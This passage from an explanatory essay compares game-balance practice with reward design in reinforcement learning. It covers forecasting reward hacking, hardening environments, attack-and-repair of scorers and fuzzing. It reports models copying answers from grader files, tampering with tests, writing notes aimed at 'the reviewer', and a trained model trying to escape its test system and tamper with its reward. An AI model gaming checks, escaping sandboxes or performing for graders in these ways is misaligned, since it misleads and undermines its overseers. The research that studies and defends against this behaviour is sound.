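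Within each type of task, the order of the three ratios matched the order of the three onsets. Both orders would match by chance one time in 36, so the result is suggestive but not conclusive. The measurement also gives little warning of the fastest exploit, which began eight steps after the measurement ended. Wang and colleagues suspect that the policy never exploited the bias in the other two settings because it so rarely produced the feature, which is what a low exposure would predict.

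#### Estimating rates too low to count

Lyu and colleagues drew 4,000 samples per policy, which was enough to find any pattern likely to take hold within 300 steps. A longer run might amplify a pattern that starts at one in a million, which 4,000 samples would almost certainly miss. In 2026 EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tried to estimate such rates with importance sampling. The researchers started the model's reasoning with text that tends to lead to an exploit, let the model finish, and then corrected for how unlikely the model was to write that opening unprompted. If the model would write an opening once in a million attempts and then exploits the loophole half the time, that opening adds one exploit per two million attempts to the estimate.

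To get natural openings for the model's reasoning, researchers fine-tuned a copy of the model on exploits without any reasoning, then asked the copy to reason. The first estimate of the exploit rate was still about 100,000 times too low, at three in a billion instead of about three in 10,000. Early exploits were mostly accidents. At one early stage, 62.5 percent of them followed reasoning with no word such as "cheat" or "bypass", so openings about cheating did not reflect how most exploits arose.

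The trend in the estimates was more useful than their size. Measured over the first few stages of training, it perfectly separated six cases in which an exploit became common from ten in which it didn't. But eight of those ten came from models trained on other material, and EleutherAI acknowledges that the task mainly distinguished models trained to exploit from models that were not. The experiments also used only fine-tuning, not RL. EleutherAI's earlier post *Investigating reward hacking* reported that reward hacking was harder than expected to elicit with RL.

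#### Asking the model about its tests

Beigi and colleagues used RL and got their warning sign by questioning the model. They showed it a fixed set of solutions that passed the flawed tests but failed the real task. They then measured the share of these solutions for which the model could recognise the failure, predict that the tests would accept the solution and explain why.

This score passed 35 percent at about step 124, some 40 steps before hacking was consistently above 25 percent. It also gave information beyond the current hacking rate. Among stages of training at which the model hacked less than 5 percent of the time, the hacking rate 20 steps later was 37 percent if the score was high and 5 percent if it was low. Beigi and colleagues describe the 35 percent threshold as descriptive, so testing it as an alarm would require a new run. The set of solutions also has to contain the exploit,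 so somebody must already know it.

### Which levels these forecasts reach

The four levels of forecast introduced with CoastRunners are whether an exploit exists, what kind it is, which one it is and when it will take over. The table shows what each group knew beforehand and what it could predict from that.

| Work | Known beforehand | Forecast | Timing of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues | 14 patterns | Which pattern comes first, and roughly when | Before training |
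| SimHack | One loophole per environment | When it takes over | Before training, using reference runs |
| Wang and colleagues | One bias per run | Which biases take longer to exploit | After 60 steps |
| Beigi and colleagues | Three loopholes | When hacking becomes common | About 40 steps ahead |
| EleutherAI | Ten exploit types | Whether each becomes common | Early in fine-tuning |

Lyu and colleagues come closest to naming the exploit itself, since they predict which of 14 patterns a policy will use, but they choose from a list based on earlier discoveries. Huang and colleagues took "{" and gibberish from the behaviour of their own policy, which had found both without help, and built a wider set of patterns around them. Johnson's team was in a similar position with the tiny cities in Civilization.

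SimHack reaches the fourth level but skips the third, because its users supply the loophole. Its reference runs must also include exploits of the loophole, so someone has to let a small model exploit it before forecasting what a larger model will do.

None of these methods forecasts an exploit that nobody has described, and an audit of the judge has the same limit. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) reports that removing one important rule from an automatic scorer changed 10 percent of its decisions, an error that nobody could detect without the true rules for comparison. Fuzzing, which generates test inputs automatically, may add new patterns to the list. Lyu and colleagues point out that fuzzing tests only the judge, so a forecaster would still have to measure how often the policy produces each pattern.

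## Design practices and the evidence that they reduce exploits

Designers can guard against an exploit without identifying it in advance. Some practices keep exploits out of the released rules, while others only shorten the time an exploit lasts once an optimizer has found it. The best evidence for a practice is a controlled comparison of the same test with and without it. A before-and-after record is weaker because other things change over the same period. Most of the evidence from games is weaker still, consisting of designers' accounts of what they did and why they think it helped.

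### Before a game's release

Magic's designers redesigned both Nadu and Oko late in development, so an obvious remedy is to retest a card after every late change. They already do this for some changes but not all. The argument for doing it more often rests on testimony, such as the account of testers catching the problem with Amped Raptor. The only controlled comparison of a similar practice comes from reinforcement learning.

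Magic's designers also print safeguards, cards meant to beat strategies that might turn out too strong. Hawley describes two that failed. Ravager Wurm, meant to counter certain powerful lands, was too weak, while Veil of Summer was so strong that it became a problem itself. A safeguard has to beat a dominant strategy without being so good against everything else that everyone plays it. Hawley's team decided to print a wider variety of milder safeguards, so that any that turned out too weak or too strong would do less damage.

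The company later made a similar mistake with Screaming Nemesis, which it banned from Standard in November 2025. Klomparens, Klomparens and colleagues (2025) explain that the card was supposed to give fast red decks a chance against opponents who had prepared for them. But it simultaneously overcame two of the main defences against those decks, gaining life and blocking with large creatures.

Existing counters sometimes hold a strategy back for a while. At a Pro Tour in early 2026, decks with Badgermole Cub made up about 40 percent of the field on the first day but won less than half of their matches against other decks. Klomparens and Klomparens (2026) concluded in February that players had the tools to beat the card. The company banned it six months later, after players had built a new deck around it.

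Some designers also take extra care with types of card that have caused trouble before. Hawley's team still makes three-mana planeswalkers, but sparingly, and it now starts by asking what a strong one could push out of play. The team already considered such cards risky before Oko, but recognizing the risk did not prevent the problems Oko caused.

Cards that improve as the card pool grows are also risky. Proft's Eidetic Memory costs two mana and rewards its owner for drawing cards. Its testers predicted that it would appear occasionally but probably not in the strongest decks. According to Klomparens and colleagues, they were right about the cards that existed at the time. The card became a major part of Standard seven months later, after a new set came out, and the company banned it along with Screaming Nemesis. For similar cards, the designers now plan to ask how likely they are to print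 more cards that combine with them. They write that the answer for Proft's Eidetic Memory was "extremely". The publisher can forecast this better than anyone else because it decides what to print.

Public previews let many players search for exploits. Players spotted Nadu's combination and The Fantasticar's strength from previews, but by then the company could no longer change the cards, so the only possible response was an early ban. A public test server for an online game is more useful because the designers can still change the numbers. However, players who find an exploit may prefer to keep it secret. Aryth's group said it saw the flaw in EVE Online's formula before the update, but it told the developers only after profiting from it for about two weeks. The evidence for previews consists of individual cases like these.

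### Advance bans

In November 2025 the company banned five cards from Historic, a format on MTG Arena, before anyone could play them there: Force of Negation, Frantic Search, Mystical Tutor, Entomb and Dark Depths. An advance ban ensures that a card causes no trouble in that format, but it also means no one can learn whether the card would have.

The company had evidence from another format for at least one of the five, Entomb. The same announcement banned it from Legacy, where a deck that relied on it had been at the top for several years. A new card has no such record, so an advance ban on one would have to be based on its text and any testing.

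Three months later the company lifted the ban on Force of Negation as part of an overhaul of the whole Historic list. On the same day it banned four other cards and unbanned six more. The reversal therefore doesn't prove that the original ban was a false alarm.

### Ban schedules and published thresholds

A ban schedule affects how long an exploit lasts after release. In 2025 a deck called Izzet Cauldron took at least five of the top eight places at three large Standard tournaments in a row. Klomparens and colleagues concede that the timing of that year's announcements hurt competitive Standard, especially in the last three months. For 2026 the company scheduled seven announcement dates, which Klomparens and Klomparens describe as opportunities to make changes, not promises.

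If a problem becomes clear at a random time, the average wait for the next date is 26 days with seven evenly spaced dates a year and 61 days with three. But more dates help only if the company is willing to act, and it passed over Badgermole Cub on several of them.

Standard improved after the November 2025 bans. Seven different decks reached the top eight of the next Pro Tour, and the February announcement included no changes to the format. This is only a before-and-after comparison, and new sets had arrived in between, so the bans may not explain the improvement.

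Riot Games publishes numerical thresholds for nerfing League of Legends champions. According to Kwak's summary of the criteria it issued in 2020 for its two main international tournaments, a champion gets a nerf when teams pick or ban it in 90 percent of games in one patch, or in 80 percent in two consecutive patches. Because bans count, a champion that teams nearly always ban can meet these thresholds even if hardly anyone plays it. A champion that stayed at 79 percent would never meet either one.

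Riot's wider system considers four groups of players, including professionals. It flags a champion for a nerf if the champion is too strong in any group, but for a buff only if it is too weak in all four. If a balanced champion has a 5 percent chance of looking too strong in each group, and the groups are independent, it has an 18.5 percent chance (1 − 0.95^4) of being wrongly flagged for a nerf. With the same chance of looking too weak in each group, it would be wrongly flagged for a buff about once in 160,000 times. Riot therefore accepts false alarms about strong champions in order to miss fewer real problems.

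Published thresholds make Riot's response easier to forecast, but they take effect only when a champion already dominates. Champions lost presence after being nerfed, but nobody has compared this drop with results from a developer that has no thresholds.

### What a count of bans would measure

Magic's dedicated Play Design team began in 2017. Even a complete count of Standard bans per year before and after that date could not show whether the team reduced exploits, because so much else changed.

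Tournament testing runs about a year ahead of the public, so the team had little chance to influence the cards released in 2017. According to Hawley, the company also gradually weakened its main sets up to Core Set 2019, released in 2018, and then deliberately strengthened them over the following year. It is unclear whether these changes would raise or lower the number of bans. Stronger cards carry more risk, but Hawley argues that a single card that is too strong does more damage in a weaker format.

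The card pool has grown as well. If sets stay in Standard for three years instead of two, a pool of 2,000 cards grows to 3,000, and the number of possible pairs rises from 2.0 million to 4.5 million. Releasing more sets per year adds further pairs. Klomparens and colleagues write that combinations of cards increasingly define Standard, more than the strength of individual cards. They say another banned card, Vivi Ornitier, became dominant largely because the designers failed to find its combination with Agatha's Soul Cauldron.

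The number of bans also depends on how willing the company is to ban. It banned three cards from Standard in November 2025 and three more in August 2026, at least three of the six partly because of a forecast that another deck would otherwise take over. A less cautious company would have banned fewer cards from the same sets. A better measure would be the share of new cards that pass a fixed win rate and level of popularity within a fixed time. The strength of the sets and the size of the card pool would still affect this measure, but changes in ban policy would affect it much less.

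### Hardening training environments

In RL, hardening an environment means closing off ways to earn the reward without doing the task. Thaman (2026) measured the effect with a controlled comparison in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*. Thirteen language models, none released after 2025, worked on tasks such as cleaning data and searching logs. In the ordinary version, the models could read files belonging to the grading system, as they can in many public tests. When asked to find certain records in a 50-megabyte log, OpenAI's o3 copied the answers from a leftover folder. When Thaman removed the folder, o3 did the work properly.

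The hardened version also randomised intermediate results, checked each step and set stricter limits on what the grader would accept. Exploits fell from 6.5 to 0.8 percent of runs, while the share of tasks completed barely changed (82.8 percent, compared with 83.2). Protecting the grading process reduced exploits by 41.5 percent on its own, and restricting file access reduced them by 36.9 percent.

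Part of the drop was automatic, because Thaman's software counted any reading of the leftover files as an exploit and the hardened version no longer contained those files. The software also checks only for known kinds of exploit, so it could miss a new one.

Thaman also tested harder versions of the tasks that offered the same opportunities to cheat, and every model cheated more often. The rate for DeepSeek-R1-Zero rose from 13.9 to 22.3 percent. Two Claude models that had not cheated on the standard tasks did so in 1.2 and 1.8 percent of runs on the harder ones. This fits Lyu and colleagues' finding that exploits became established only on hard problems.

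Thaman tested finished models, and even a rate of 0.8 percent may be too high during training. With the 256 answers per step that Lyu and colleagues used, that rate would give an exposure of about 2.0 if every exploit were of the same kind and earned the reward. In their experiments, patterns began to take hold at an exposure of 1.92. The comparison is rough because the models and tasks were different.

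Developers who train models to repair real software have described similar measures. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that models retrieved the official fix from a project's saved history or copied the missing code from another folder. The researchers deleted those sources and protected the test files from tampering. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes keeping a project's history only up to the point where the task begins, and deleting logs and leftover files that could reveal the solution. Both are developers' accounts of their own work. The *Maco-RL* researchers found the leaks by watching what models had already exploited, so their clean-up worked much like a ban list.

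### Attacking again after every repair

Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, tested a practice much like retesting after every late change. They had a weaker language model repair the scoring software for computing tasks, then measured how often stronger models could still cheat it. The method works as follows:

1. Move the scoring software to a separate, isolated system and copy over only the files that the task asks for.
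2. Have the weaker model look for a way to pass without doing the task, and show it the scoring code.
3. If it succeeds, have a model write a repair.
4. Accept the repair only if a review finds that the task is unchanged, known honest solutions still pass and a fresh attempt can still solve the task.
5. Attack the repaired version, and continue for up to 15 rounds.

For comparison, the researchers collected up to 15 successful attacks on the separated version and then made a single repair. The table shows the results when Claude Opus 5 attempted 102 tasks.

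| Version | Honest attempts that passed | Successful attacks, code hidden | Successful attacks, code visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 99.3% |
| Separate system only | 94.4% | 30.1% | 96.1% |
| Single repair | 93.8% | 24.5% | 83.3% |
| Repeated attack and repair | 91.2% | 12.1% | 63.1% |

Repeated retesting did better than a single repair. In one task, the single repair still relied on a comparison function that a cheating program could replace. Repeated retesting initially left the same flaw, but the attacker exploited it in a later round and the next repair removed it. Opus 5 then cheated in all three of its attempts on the version repaired once, and in none of its attempts on the version repaired repeatedly.

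Later rounds bring smaller gains, however. When Opus 5 could see the scoring code, the first two rounds reduced its success rate by 19 percentage points and the last five by only four. At the end, it still succeeded in nearly two-thirds of attempts. A round that finds no exploits doesn't prove that the software is safe, just as a clean run of RAID could not confirm that a fix to the hockey goalie had worked. The attackers also had instructions to cheat, so these figures measure what a model can exploit, not how often it would do so without being told to.

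People who search for exploits in any rule system should see the complete rules, like the players who found Nadu's combination by reading the card. In one variation of the experiment, the weaker model could not see the scoring code, and attacks on the finished software with the code visible succeeded 91.2 percent of the time, instead of 63.1 percent. A careless repair, like an excessive nerf, removes legitimate strategies along with the exploit. When the researchers skipped the checks in step 4, successful attacks fell from 63.1 to 57.5 percent, but only 71.2 percent of honest attempts passed.

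Repeated patching during training may never remove every loophole. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026), Liu, Mou and colleagues trained a model in 72 simulated systems of social rules, such as share-trading regulations, and added a written patch each time it exploited a loophole. The model kept finding new loopholes, and they became subtler.

In 32 of the systems, the researchers had restored real regulations to their form before governments closed known loopholes. The trained model rediscovered 61 percent of these loopholes. Sampling from the model without that training found 54 percent, so it may have drawn many of them from its original training data rather than forecast them.

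### Fuzzing the scorer before training

*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applies fuzzing to automatic scorers. A program generates wrong answers of known kinds and gives each one to both a flawed scorer and a stricter one. Any answer that only the flawed scorer accepts points to a bug. The strict scorers accepted no wrong answers, while the flawed scorers accepted 83 percent of wrong mathematics answers, 87 percent of wrong commands to other software and 56 percent of wrong programs.

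Ray planted the bugs and designed the strict scorers to catch them, so the zeros are weak evidence. The effects of the individual fixes are more useful. In mathematics, requiring a marker such as "Final answer:" reduced the false-positive rate from 83 to 23 percent, and adding a check for contradictory answers made no further difference. For programs, no measured errors remained once the scorer stopped accepting printed text as proof that a program worked and ran hidden tests as well as visible ones.

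Ray also tested existing software. An open-source mathematics scorer called math-verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers, all 10 of the same kind. A stricter scorer accepted none of the wrong answers and all 40 correct ones. But these 100 cases were artificial, and the hand-written rules that Huang and colleagues tested did reject some correct answers. Another program accepted none of 80 wrong commands, but only because it could not read any of them, so a low false-positive rate alone does not show that a checker works.

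Ray did not train a language model, so the effect of fuzzing on real training is unknown. Better scorers do seem to help during training. *Gaia2* (2026) describes RL experiments in which an agent learned to put increasingly complex code into its outputs until a language-model judge accepted wrong answers. After the researchers added a check on output style, the exploit did not return in later runs. This result is a before-and-after comparison for only one exploit.

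*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares models trained with two judges, one that agreed with a reference panel on 76 to 82 percent of decisions and one that agreed on 92 percent. The more accurate judge reduced exploitation, but the model trained with it still earned some credit throughout training that the panel would have refused. The more accurate judge also cost much more to run.

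### When repair falls behind

Developers also have to repair environments as fast as they create them. *SimHack* justifies forecasting partly by citing Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which reported that loopholes had begun to outpace repair. Anthropic published the report on 31 August, after its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests.

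Anthropic writes that by the spring it was producing RL environments faster than its systems could vet them. A person had to decide on every environment that the automated review flagged, and "reward hacks and misconfigurations started outpacing our ability to filter or fix them". This describes a shortage of reviewing capacity at one company during rapid growth, and does not show that environments cannot be repaired. Misconfigurations also include faults that no model could exploit.

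In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt the review process. It flagged more than 10 percent of the environments for reward hacking, broken tasks or other faults, and reinstated them only after fixing them. Some flawed environments still passed review, sometimes because reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. In a September follow-up, Anthropic repeated that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance.

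The company suspects that this work prevented worse incidents, but it has an interest in that conclusion. In an experiment, it trained a model on 80 real environments that earlier models had exploited or reviewers had found exploitable. In simulations, the resulting model tried to break out of its test system, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. The same model misbehaved less before this training. This is good evidence that flawed environments can do harm, but it doesn't show how much harm a partial clean-up prevents.

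### Which practices carry over to reward design

Most of the practices from games have a counterpart in RL.

| Practice in games | Counterpart in reward design | Main effect | Best evidence from either field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retesting late changes | Attacking the scorer again after each repair | Prevents exploits | Controlled comparison |
| Safeguard cards | Extra checks and hidden tests | Prevents exploits | Before-and-after record |
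| Caution with risky types of card | Removing known sources of leaks | Prevents exploits | Controlled comparison |
| Previews and test servers | Showing the scoring code to attackers before training | Prevents exploits if the rules can still change | Controlled comparison |
| Advance bans | Leaving out suspect environments | Prevents exploits | Testimony |
| Ban schedules | Reviewing a training run at fixed intervals | Shortens their life | Testimony |
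| Published thresholds | Stopping a run at a set exploit rate | Shortens their life | Before-and-after record |

Advance bans may suit RL better than games. A developer with thousands of environments loses little by leaving out a doubtful one, while players may have paid for a banned card. Ban schedules suit RL less well, because an exploit can become dominant within a hundred training steps. If other loopholes remain, blocking a single pattern, as Lyu and colleagues did, only delays exploitation, as does the problem order that SimHack's researchers chose.

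### Habits that outlast a fix

When a publisher bans a card, players stop using it in tournaments as soon as the ban takes effect, but a trained policy may keep using an exploit that no longer works until further training makes it less likely. Under GRPO this can be slow. If a policy still tries the old exploit in 99 percent of its attempts and solves the problem properly in the rest, only 8 percent of groups of eight answers (1 − 0.99^8) will contain a correct one. In the other groups every answer scores zero, so the policy learns nothing from them. If it uses the exploit in 80 percent of attempts, 83 percent of groups will contain a correct answer. A repair should therefore work much faster if it comes early.

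The experiments on lasting habits give mixed results. In a coding experiment, Beigi and colleagues found that training with a correct score suppressed hacking but didn't remove what the model had learned about the loopholes. Hacking returned quickly when they restored the flawed tests. They also identified patterns in the model's internal activity linked to what it had learned about the loopholes. Suppressing these patterns reduced hacking and left most of the model's coding ability intact.

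*Countdown-Code* describes a habit that disappeared much more easily. During training, the prompt for two models included a sentence about a loophole, and the models exploited the loophole in nearly every attempt. When the researchers removed the sentence, the models almost stopped exploiting it, so the habit seems to have depended on the instruction.

This dependence on context can also hide misbehavior from tests. The Decoder reports on an Anthropic study in which a model that had learned to reward hack also became misaligned in other ways. Later training on human feedback made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when programming, so a developer who tested only conversations would have missed the problem.

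A model can also keep using an exploit without further training because it still has the trick in memory. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports on models that played ten games of Wordle in a row with access to a hidden file containing the answer. Once a model had used the file, it almost always did so again. The file remained available, so the experiment doesn't show what the models would have done after a fix.

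In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that its Mythos Preview model was writing notes to "the reviewer", even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The habit had spread beyond the training environments that encouraged it, so fixing those environments might not have removed it. Anthropic went back to a copy of the model from three days earlier, changed the environments and resumed training. Game designers can't make players forget an exploit in this way. But a developer has to notice the habit before going back would discard too much training, and Anthropic says it did not detect an earlier model's tendency to reward hack until late in training.
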